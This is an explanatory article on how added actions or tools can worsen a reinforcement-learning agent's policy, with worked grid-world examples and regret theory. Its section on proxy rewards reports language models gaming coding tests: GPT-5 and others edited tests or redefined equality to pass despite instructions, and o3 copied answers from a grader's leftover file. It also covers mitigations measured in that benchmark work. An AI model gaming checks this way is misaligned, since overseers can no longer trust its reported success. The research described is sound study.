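# Why giving a reinforcement-learning agent more actions can make its policy worse

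## Actions, policies and the ways an action space can grow

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Extra actions can reduce the reward it earns, although one would expect them to help or at worst make no difference. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained an agent on scenarios from the video game Doom, and it earned less with the game's full controls than with a reduced set. In a scenario where it has to climb down into a cave, it earned about 41 points with the full controls and 147 with the reduced set. They point out that the full controls in principle allow better play in every scenario.

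### States, actions and policies

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a from its action space (the set of actions open to it at that point), receives a reward r and moves to a new state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones:

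G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …

The action value q(s,a) is the average return the agent gets if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and can move one square north, south, east or west. The state is the agent's square. Reaching the top-right corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other moves give 0. The shortest route takes eight moves, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the best possible return from the start is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

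Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms for such problems, keeps a table of estimated action values Q(s,a). Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it picks one at random. After each step it corrects the entry it has just used, where s′ is the new state and α a small step size:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′, so an added action enters the calculation even where the agent never takes it. According to *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011), the estimates approach the values of the best policy if the agent visits every state-action pair often enough and the step sizes meet certain conditions. The grid has 96 such pairs (24 squares other than the goal, with four actions each), and every new action adds 24.

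Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the common softmax form, each action has a preference h(s,a), and its probability is e^h(s,a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The agent samples an action and compares the result with the average for that state. The difference is the advantage A, and the update is:

h(s,a) ← h(s,a) + α·A·(1 − π(a|s)) for the sampled action

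h(s,b) ← h(s,b) − α·A·π(b|s) for every other action b

A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of the sampled action and lowers the probability of every other action, including those the agent has never tried. The increase is smaller when there are more actions to choose from. Starting from equal probabilities, one update with α·A = 1 raises the sampled action's probability from 25% to 48% with four actions, but from 12.5% to 28% with eight. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular refinement, limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO usually uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the average.

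A critic as large as the language model it helps train takes substantial memory and compute. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath work, doesn't use a critic. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) addresses. In the standard version, all the tokens of an attempt share one advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A pointless search in a successful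 attempt therefore gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

All these methods face the difficulties of exploration and credit assignment. Exploration means taking actions of uncertain value to learn what that value is. Q-learning explores through ε, and a softmax policy explores by sampling, as long as its probabilities are not close to zero. Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward. In one of the Doom scenarios, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone, and the hardest level adds decoys that weigh it down and earn nothing. The agent cannot tell from the reward at delivery which of the items earned it, and none of the agents that Tomilin and colleagues trained learned to leave the decoys alone.

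### Language models with tools

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this already makes it a policy: the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model's softmax output gives the probabilities. A tool is an external operation that the model can call during a task, such as search, code execution or image cropping. To call one, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, usually between special markers. The surrounding software runs the operation and appends the result to the model's context, so the result becomes part of the state for later decisions. *RLFactory* (2025), a training framework for such agents, excludes the result's tokens, called "observation tokens", from the training loss because the model did not write them.

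What counts as one action is partly a matter of convention. If each token is an action, a new tool adds no actions, because the vocabulary stays the same and only the environment's response to certain strings changes. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, treats one complete model output as one action and the tools as part of the environment. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines the action space as the union of free text and operations on the outside world. The survey's definition is the most convenient for asking what a new tool does, because it counts a language-model agent's tool calls as actions alongside its text. An enlargement is then any addition to this action space that leaves the task and the reward unchanged.

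The token level still matters for learning. An environment executes a command only once it is complete, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the reward to the token that ends the command and zero to the others. Random tokens would almost never form a valid tool call. Exploration with tools therefore depends heavily on what the model already tends to write, whereas a Doom agent pressing buttons at random will eventually press each of them.

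### Six kinds of enlargement

Different kinds of added actions affect learning differently, and the grid world can illustrate each kind. The last column gives the best possible return from the start state once the agent has the new actions, again with γ = 0.9.

| Kind | Buttons added to the grid world | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A second "north" | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant | "Wait", which uses up a step | 0.48 |
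| Harmful | "Reset", which sends the agent back to the start | 0.48 |
| Useful but hard to use | "Dig": three digs in a row, on one square two moves from the start, drop the agent at the goal | 0.66 |
| Finer-grained | Half-square moves in the four directions | 0.48 |
| Temporally extended | "Run north" and "run east", which continue to the wall at one square per step | 0.48 |

Irrelevant actions use up trials. An agent that picks at random among four moves and one "wait" wastes a fifth of its steps, and with sixteen such useless actions it wastes four fifths. Adding a second "north" to the four moves wastes no steps, but it biases random play, so the agent goes north two times in five and east only one time in five. Duplicating every action once removes this bias, and the best direct comparison of duplicate and irrelevant actions used that kind of duplication. In *Scalable Option Learning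 in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the agent chose among options, which are actions that run a sub-policy for several steps before handing back control. Adding one copy of each useful option left performance about the same on two dungeon-game tasks. Adding options unrelated to the task slowed learning on both, although the agent caught up with enough training.

Redundant actions can do little harm even without the symmetry. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) trained agents on Atari games with either only the actions each game needs or all eighteen the console offers. Averaged over the games, there was no clear difference, and in the racing game Enduro the full set did better, although its extra actions added nothing new.

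Pressing a harmful button does more damage than pressing an irrelevant one. With "reset" among five equally likely buttons, the agent has only a 17% chance of getting through eight steps, the fewest that reach the goal, without pressing it. Less drastic actions can also slow learning. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game, Kanervisto and colleagues found that agents learned more slowly with every set of controls that included a backward button than with the sets that left it out. They attributed this to backward steps cancelling forward ones during random exploration. Each curve averages only three training runs, but the pattern held across all the control schemes they tried. In their harder Doom scenarios, however, larger button sets that included backward movement gave better results, so whether an action is harmful depends on the task as much as on the action.

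"Dig" is the only button in the table that raises the best possible return, but early in training an agent can hardly distinguish it from "wait" because the first two digs produce nothing. Even on the right square, an agent choosing at random with equal probability among five buttons digs three times in a row with a probability of 1 in 125, and a dig anywhere else wastes a step. Doom's weapon-hauling scenario has a similar action. The "use" button drops everything the agent is carrying, which can help later, for instance by getting rid of heavy items far from the delivery zone. No agent that Tomilin and colleagues trained learned to do this; the agents avoided heavy weapons instead.

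Finer-grained actions give an agent more precise control, but they also give it more actions and more states to learn about. In the grid, half-square moves double the number of actions and raise the number of possible positions from 25 to 81, so a Q-learning agent's table grows from 96 entries to 640. The extra precision is wasted if the task doesn't need it. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) describes a test in which an agent pushes a cart with one of 501 levels of force. A small, well-chosen subset of those levels earned nearly the same reward with less computation, although the test sorted the cart's possible situations into just 125 states, which may have limited the benefit of finer control. When extra precision does let the agent do more, training time becomes the constraint. In *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic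 Scene Graph Generation* (2026), a navigation agent with an enlarged set of movements had not clearly plateaued by the end of its training budget. Splitting each movement into components, with a separate choice for each, gave strong performance much earlier.

Temporally extended actions reduce the number of decisions in an episode but add to the choices at each one. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025) gives the size of the search as f^N, where f is the number of actions per decision and N the number of decisions. With single moves, the grid has 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, 70 of which reach the goal. With the two runs added, there are 6² = 36 sequences of two decisions, two of which reach it. This large gain depends on the goal being in a corner. If the goal were the middle square and counted as reached only when an action ended on it, both runs would overshoot.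 The shortest route would still take four decisions, but among 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences instead of 4⁴ = 256. The formula assumes that every added action leads somewhere new, so it overstates how much duplicate actions add to the search.

In practice, enlarging an action space usually adds several kinds of action at once. Doom's full controls comprise 864 button combinations and two continuous aiming movements, while the reduced sets have 6 to 54 discrete actions. The "use" action has an effect in only some scenarios. A sidestep replaces the slower sequence of turning, walking and turning back. Continuous aiming allows finer adjustments than turning by fixed amounts. Tomilin and colleagues added all of these together, so it is unclear which of them lowered the scores.

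### Actions added before and after training

When an action space grows matters as much as how it grows. If an action is present from the start of training, the agent has to explore it, estimate its value and divide credit between it and the other actions. The added action can make the policy worse even if the final policy never uses it, because it changed the experience the agent learned from.

An action added after training has no such history, so somebody has to set its value in a Q-learning agent's table by hand. At the start of the trained grid world, the best move has a value of 0.48. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will never press a new button there if the button's value is set to 0, and will press it at once if the value is set to 1, regardless of what the button does. Setting a high initial value is a recognised way to force exploration if the agent is still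 learning, but an agent that has stopped learning can't correct the value.

Language models avoid this problem because they can read about a new tool. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, separate methods that guide a frozen model through its prompt from methods that train tool use by reward. They find that prompting adapts easily to new tools but tends to be less stable on long or complex tasks. How well a prompted model uses a new tool then depends on the tool's description. In the experimental set-up of *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the agent knows only what its tools' descriptions and outputs contain about them. The description also becomes part of the context, and therefore of the state, in which the model makes all its other choices, so a new tool can change a trained model's behaviour even if the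 model never calls it.

Some cases fall in between, such as when a developer adds a tool to a trained model and then resumes reinforcement learning. The model has to explore the tool as it would any new action, but it starts from a policy that already favours other ways of doing the task.

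## Why more actions cannot hurt a perfect learner, and where that argument stops

The Doom agents that Tomilin and colleagues trained did worse with the full controls, even though those controls allow better play. The result is surprising because a short argument seems to show that extra actions can never do harm. It has three premises:

1. Every policy that the agent could follow before is still available and still has the same effects.
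2. The reward that the agent maximises measures what its designers want.
3. The agent finds the best policy available to it.

If all of them are true, an enlargement cannot make the outcome worse. Write A for the old action space, A⁺ for the enlarged one and J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Let π* be the best policy under A. The same policy exists under A⁺, where it gives every new action a probability of zero. Its effects have not changed, so it still earns J(π*). The best policy under A⁺ is at least as good as every other policy under A⁺, including π*. Therefore:

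max J(π) over policies in A⁺ ≥ max J(π) over policies in A

The proof holds for any number of added actions of any kind. In the grid world, adding a thousand "reset" actions leaves the best possible return at 0.48, while adding "dig" raises it to 0.66.

However, the inequality compares two best achievable policies, and an agent earns the return of its found policy. The difference between them is the agent's shortfall, so:

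change in found return = rise in best achievable return − rise in shortfall

Suppose an agent without "dig" learns the shortest route and earns 0.48. With "dig", it learns to dig twice to no effect and then walk to the goal, which takes ten steps and earns 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The best achievable return has risen by 0.18, but the agent now falls 0.27 short of it instead of matching it, so it earns 0.09 less than before.

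### When the old actions lose their old effects

An action's effect can depend on other people or programs, and they may behave differently once new actions are available. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in 1968, showing that a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End likewise takes T/100. The drivers split evenly, because otherwise some could save time by switching. Each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

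Now add a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link and on to End takes 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes, which saves almost 25. Others follow, and both variable roads fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back to an old route, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

Drivers could still follow the old pattern and take 65 minutes, but it is no longer stable, because any one of them can save time by switching to the link. A planner who assigned all 4,000 routes could keep the average at 65 minutes by leaving the link empty, or lower it slightly, to 64.7 minutes, by sending 500 drivers across it. The superset argument therefore holds for a single decision-maker who controls all the traffic, but not for thousands of drivers who each minimise their own time. The same limit applies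 to several learning agents in a shared environment, because each agent's policy is part of the others' environment.

An extra option can hurt the party that has it, even if the other party gets no new options. A seller who can only charge 90 for something worth 100 to the buyer will sell it for 90. If the seller can also charge 60, and the buyer knows this, the buyer can hold out for the lower price. The seller could still refuse, but the buyer no longer expects a refusal.

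None of this explains the Doom results. The monsters in Doom react only to the actions the agent takes, not to which actions are available, so each old policy still earns the same reward as before.

Listing a tool may change how a language model behaves, because the tool's description is part of the prompt. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, ran eight language models on programming problems, both without tools and with a command line, Python, a text editor and a tool for writing down thoughts. Some models solved fewer of the ordinary problems when they had the tools. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of a tool's description, because the models with tools could also use them and had 25 turns instead of 10.

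### When the reward is only a proxy

The proof shows that adding actions cannot lower the highest attainable reward, but if the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, the real outcome can still get worse. Suppose a sensor at the goal square of the grid world gives the reward, and a new button triggers the sensor from anywhere. The best possible return rises from 0.48 to 1, and a perfect learner stops going to the goal. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking, and better learning makes the problem worse.

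Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards and then scored them on the intended ones. They tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the intended reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

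In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, but it made the average commute longer.

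Pan and colleagues varied the action space only in the traffic simulation, where the agent chose each car's acceleration and they rounded it to the nearest multiple of a step size ε. Halving ε keeps all the old settings and adds new ones between them, so it strictly enlarges the action space. With the size of the agent's neural network fixed, finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the intended reward.

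This differs from the sensor example, where the new action raises the proxy reward. If the traffic agents had used their finer control to exploit the flaw more fully, their proxy reward should have risen too. More likely, many policies earn about the same proxy reward but different intended rewards, and finer control changed which of these policies the agents found. The result comes from one simulation, so it shows that finer actions can have this effect, but not how often they do.

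Experiments on language-model agents can more easily isolate the effect of a single ability, because researchers can add or remove it without retraining the model. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. A model that follows the specification must fail such a test, so any model that passes has cheated. The researchers told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time when it could read and edit the test files.

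Hiding the test files cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the files read-only restored performance on those tasks and prevented the models from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly in that way. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises the test's input or redefining "equals" so that every comparison returns true. Hiding the tests probably reduced cheating more by removing the opportunity than by making the models less inclined to cheat, because a model that can't see a faulty test can't know which wrong answer would pass.

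An added action can also make cheating rarer. Zhong and colleagues gave the models a way to end the task by flagging it for a human. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, the models had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, even after they noticed that a test was wrong. The new instructions that came with the option may explain part of the improvement, since wording alone can have a large effect. On a different set of tasks, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

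Some added actions help models both solve tasks honestly and cheat. When the models could submit several solutions and see which tests had failed, their average success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%.

An agent cannot pass the altered tasks honestly, which might exaggerate the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can solve honestly. One requires extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found an answer file the grader had left there, and copied the answers in two calls. Across 13 models, the average rate of such exploits was 6.5%. Removing access to files that the task did not require lowered it to 4.1%. Combining this with three other measures, such as stricter checks on intermediate steps, lowered it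 to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* had hurt honest work because the tests helped the models write correct code, but an honest solution to Thaman's tasks never needed the grader's files.

Task difficulty matters as well as the number of available exploits. When Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the exploits, all 13 models exploited more often, with o3's rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6%. Models apparently become more inclined to take shortcuts as the honest route gets longer.

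Finding and closing every shortcut is difficult. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models were explicitly told to cheat on 1,860 tasks. They succeeded on 409 (22%). The models often found several exploits for the same task, so blocking one could leave others open. The 22% measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often a model would cheat unprompted.

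All these language-model experiments used models that were already trained, so they show which flaws a model exploits, not what it would learn from training with those flaws present. Thaman provides limited evidence about training by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two share the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

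### Why the found policy falls short of the best one

Even with fixed effects and the right reward, an agent still has to find the best policy, and "Dig" shows why this can be hard. On the square where digging works, the agent is six moves from the goal, and walking there earns 0.59 from that point on. Digging once before walking earns 0.53 and digging twice before walking earns 0.48, but digging three times earns 0.81. A perfect learner compares whole policies and picks the three digs, but if a learner changes its policy one step at a time, its return falls twice before it rises.

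*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) divides the error of a learned prediction rule into three parts. Approximation error arises because the learner considers a limited family of rules, which may not include a perfect one. Estimation error arises because the learner has limited examples. Optimisation error arises because the learner stops before finding the rule in the family that best fits those examples. A larger family reduces approximation error but increases estimation error and takes longer to search.

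The same division works for policies. Let π_class be the best policy that the agent's network can represent, and π_data the one among those that looks best given the experience collected so far:

J(best) − J(found) = [J(best) − J(π_class)] + [J(π_class) − J(π_data)] + [J(π_data) − J(found)]

The three brackets correspond to the limits of the network, the limits of the data and imperfect optimisation. Bottou and Bousquet assume that the examples come from a fixed source, but a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own, so the three parts affect one another. For example, an agent that wrongly favours "wait" will collect less experience of walking.

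The network's limits are rarely the main problem. A network with one output per action can nearly reproduce its old policy by giving the new actions very low probabilities. A table with a separate entry for every state and action can represent any policy, so its approximation error is zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that policy-gradient learning with such a table converges to the best policy. Under the conditions of that proof, added actions can delay learning but cannot make the policy permanently worse. Neural networks have no such guarantee in general, because they may be unable to represent the best policy.

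*Where to Intervene* (2025) tested whether larger networks make up for the extra actions. On simulated robots, it compared an agent that used all the available actions, including redundant ones, with one that learned to select a subset. Network size had some influence on the agent with all the actions, but the selective agent did better at every size, which suggests that network size is not the main problem.

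With more actions, the same amount of experience gives the agent less data about each one. In the grid world with four moves, 9,600 steps give each state-action pair an average of 100 trials. Adding sixteen useless buttons cuts the average to 20. How much this hurts depends on how the agent explores.

Optimisation can fail even when the agent has collected good experience. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average return of a learned policy with that of the best 5% of the episodes the agent had generated. A large gap between the two means the agent has found good behaviour but failed to learn it, whereas poor returns even in the best episodes mean it has not explored well enough. On many of the harder games, the best episodes had two to three times the return of the learned policy, and more training did not close the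 gap. A bonus for exploring new states raised the returns but widened the gap.

Some of that gap reflects luck, and some reflects the random moves an agent makes to explore. Berseth ruled out luck by including fully deterministic games, where repeating the same actions gives the same score, and the gap remained. In one of these, a small version of Breakout, the agent came close to its best episodes once it stopped making random moves, so those moves explained much of the gap in that game.

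Berseth did not vary the action space, but the same comparison could show why adding actions makes a policy worse. If the agent's best episodes get worse, the new actions are interfering with exploration. If its best episodes stay as good while the average falls, the problem is optimisation or the limits of the network, and trying larger networks would help to distinguish the two.

### Three ways a policy can get worse

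A policy can get worse in three senses, each of which calls for a different experiment.

**Lower return at equal budget** means that the agent with more actions gets less reward after the same amount of training. We can test this by training agents with the small and the large action space for the same number of steps, several times each, and comparing their average returns. Both kinds of agent need equally careful tuning, because settings chosen for four actions may be poor for twenty.

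*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) compares an agent that chose among three bet sizes with one that chose among nine. Each agent bets against a statistical hypothesis as data come in, and rejects the hypothesis if it wins enough before a deadline. Both had three hours of training and the same amount of data. The agent with nine bet sizes was more likely to reject the hypothesis early, but slightly less likely to have rejected it by the deadline. The paper suggests that the larger action space was harder to optimise within the budget. Only longer training could show whether the disadvantage is temporary.

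Adding actions can also make results less reliable even when the average stays the same. In the cart-pushing test in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, the full set of force levels matched the small subset on average, but its results varied much more across 30 repetitions, so a developer who trains only one agent with the full set runs a greater risk of getting a bad one.

Extra actions can lower an agent's return at convergence, meaning that it earns less even after it has stopped improving. Testing for this requires training agents with and without the extra actions until their learning curves are flat, and then well beyond that point, since a flat stretch can be temporary. Duplicate actions are especially useful for this test because they don't change the best achievable policy, so any loss must come from learning.

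*Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning* (2022) used duplicate actions in a task where the agent controls a pendulum. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network. As the number of duplicates grew, learning eventually suffered, and at the setting N = 50 the DQN learned more slowly and ended at a worse level of performance. A comparison learner that knew which actions were equivalent did as well as an agent without any duplicates. The DQN therefore did worse because it failed to apply what it learned about one action to its copies, not because the task itself had become harder.

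With more actions available, an agent can end up relying on fewer actions or strategies than it otherwise would. In *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a standard policy-gradient agent with a critic did worse in a maze as the number of actions grew, although the goal stayed the same. On two other tasks with very many actions, it mostly chose actions that brought a reward within a single step and failed to plan further ahead.

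One way to test whether a larger action space has harmed an agent is to change the situation so that its favoured action no longer works, for instance by blocking a corridor, and see whether it copes worse than an agent trained with the smaller action space. This is a better test than counting how often the agent uses each action, because a good agent also stops using actions that are useless. The best policy in the grid world, for example, uses only "north" and "east". For a language model, the equivalent is to take the tool away and check whether the model can still solve problems that it solved before it was trained with the tool.

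## Exploration: the trials that each added action costs

Suppose an agent earns a reward only for one exact sequence of ten actions, and any wrong action ends the attempt. With four actions there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, so random play finds the reward about once in 1.05 million attempts. Adding two actions that are always wrong raises the number of sequences to 6¹⁰, so random play finds the reward about once in 60 million attempts. Increasing the number of actions by half therefore makes the search take about 58 times as many attempts.

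Two extra actions that do nothing lengthen the search much less. The agent wastes a third of its presses on them, but the other two thirds are as likely to be right as before. It still needs about 1.05 million attempts, and each takes 1.5 times as many steps. This assumes no time limit. If every attempt stops after ten steps, a single wasted press makes it fail, and the odds are one in 60 million again. With a limit of 15 steps, the odds are about one in 1.7 million.

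Duplicating all four actions doesn't change the odds, because the number of sequences rises from 4¹⁰ to 8¹⁰ while the number that succeed rises from one to 2¹⁰. Duplicating only one action improves the odds to one in 610,000 if the winning sequence uses that action four times, but worsens them to one in 9.8 million if the sequence never uses it.

An added action can also shorten the search. If a fifth action opens a second route to the reward that takes only five steps, random play finds that route on average once in 5⁵, or 3,125, attempts. The effect of added actions on search time therefore depends far more on how they change the share of random sequences that end in a reward than on how many actions are added.

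Random play is a fair model of the start of training, when the agent has never seen a reward and has no reason to prefer one action to another. But an agent playing at random learns nothing from failed attempts. Suppose instead that the agent can see how far it has got and always tries a new action at the first unsolved step. Each failure then rules out one action at one step. The agent needs at most 31 attempts with four actions and 51 with six, so each added action adds at most ten attempts. Under random play, going from four actions to six multiplies the number of attempts needed by 58.

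### The cost in the worst case

Theorists use regret to measure the performance an agent loses by following a learning policy instead of the best one from the start (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and K actions. Each action gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown average. The regret over T rounds is T times the average reward of the best action, minus the expected total reward from the actions the agent chooses.

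In the worst case, this regret grows in proportion to √(KT). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives this as a lower limit for every algorithm, up to a constant factor, and describes an algorithm, MOSS, that reaches it. A rough calculation explains the square root. To tell apart two actions whose averages differ by Δ, an agent needs about 1/Δ² trials of each, so comparing all K actions takes about K/Δ² trials. If Δ is about √(K/T), those trials use up all T rounds. The agent may then spend most of its time on the wrong action, losing Δ per round, for a total of about T·√(K/T) = √(KT). This gap is roughly the worst case, because the agent would find the best action sooner if the gap were larger and lose less by missing it if the gap were smaller.

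Doubling the number of actions therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by √2, an increase of 41%. Ignoring the constant factor, an agent with four actions has a worst-case regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round. With eight actions, its regret is 283, and it needs 20,000 rounds to bring the average back to 0.02. Twice as many actions therefore require twice as much data for the same average loss.

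Algorithms get close to this limit by favouring actions that have had few trials. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) describes one of them, UCB-1. It adds a bonus of √(2·log T / n) to each action's average reward so far, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action, and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is infinite for an untried action, so the agent must try every added action at least once. UCB-1's regret is higher than the minimum by a factor of √(log T).

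Duplicate actions need not add any trials, even in the worst case. Zhu and Nowak (2020), in *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, consider n actions of which m are tied for best. The difficulty depends on the ratio n/m, because a random sample of about n/m actions has a good chance of including one of the best. Duplicating every action doubles both n and m, so the ratio stays the same. However, to benefit from this, the agent must be given extra information, such as the ratio or the average reward of the best action. Zhu and Nowak prove that without such information no algorithm can be optimal at every level of difficulty. The guarantee for MOSS, for example, worsens as n grows, whether or not the new actions are copies. The problem is most severe when there are more actions than rounds, as when a video site has more films than it will get visits from any one user. Many standard algorithms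 would spend every visit trying a new film.

With more than one state, the agent has to learn about every action in every state. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) considers an agent that plays episodes of H steps, for T steps in total, in an environment with S states and A actions. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the agent's current policy, summed over all episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm has a regret of order √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound for this setting. As before, the number of actions is under the square root, so doubling it raises the regret by 41%.

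The result holds only once T exceeds H³S³A. For a grid of 24 squares with four moves and episodes of eight steps, that is 28 million steps, far more than it takes to solve such a grid. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes the condition. It also converts regret into the number of episodes an agent needs to come within ε of the best return. That number is about SAH³/ε², so here too, doubling the number of actions doubles the number of episodes needed.

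These guarantees apply only to agents that direct their exploration towards what they know least about. Azar and colleagues point out that undirected methods, such as taking an occasional random action in Q-learning, may take exponentially long to learn. Most game-playing agents explore this way, and when rewards are rare, extra actions can add as many trials for them as for random play in the ten-step example.

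PPO agents usually explore with the help of an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* mentions this bonus in explaining why useless options slowed its agent, since it encourages the agent to keep sampling all of them. The waste grows with the number of actions. For a single decision, the policy that maximises the reward plus τ times the entropy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/τ), where q is the action's value. Suppose one action is best and every other action is worse by 5τ. The agent then chooses a worse action about 1.3% of the time if there are two of them, and about 40% of the time if there are a hundred. A smaller τ reduces the waste, but it also reduces exploration.

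### Why learning is often easier than that

A worst-case bound covers the hardest environment of a given size, and most environments are easier. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examines 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. In many of them, the best action if the agent acts randomly afterwards is also the best action if it acts optimally afterwards. A simple algorithm that relies on this property found the best policy in fewer steps than a deep Q-network in more than half of the environments.

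In the grid world, a step towards the goal makes random play more likely to reach it soon, so the agent can learn the first step without having found the whole route. In the ten-step example, the right first action also improves the chances of random play, but only from one in 1.05 million to one in 262,000, and an agent would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to notice the difference. Useless actions make random play less likely to reach the goal soon but don't change which actions come out best, so an agent in an environment like the grid can tolerate quite a few of them.

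Agents can also apply what they learn about one action to similar ones. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys bounds that replace the number of states times the number of actions with a measure of the problem's structure. If rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features of each state and action, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, however many actions there are. An added action then raises the bound only if describing it takes new features. But Steier warns that the features inside an arbitrary deep network don't satisfy this assumption, so the bound does not apply to most game-playing agents. The deep Q-network that did worse with many duplicate actions in the pendulum task failed to generalise even between identical actions.

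Language models seem to be the clearest exception to the worst case. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the vocabulary of Llama-3 as 128,000 tokens, and the model can choose any of them at every step. A uniformly random search for one particular ten-token sequence would take about 10⁵¹ attempts. But a pretrained model assigns a very low probability to almost all of those tokens at any given point. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, it produces the right sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, regardless of the size of the vocabulary.

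*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) defines coverage as the extent to which a pretrained model already produces near-optimal responses. It shows that good coverage shrinks the search and that efficient learning is impossible without it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by using supervised training to raise or lower the probability that a model would write a target string, then applying reinforcement learning that rewarded only that string. Models that initially gave the string practically no probability never learned to write it, and neither did the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model. On a math task, a model that had first been shown the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

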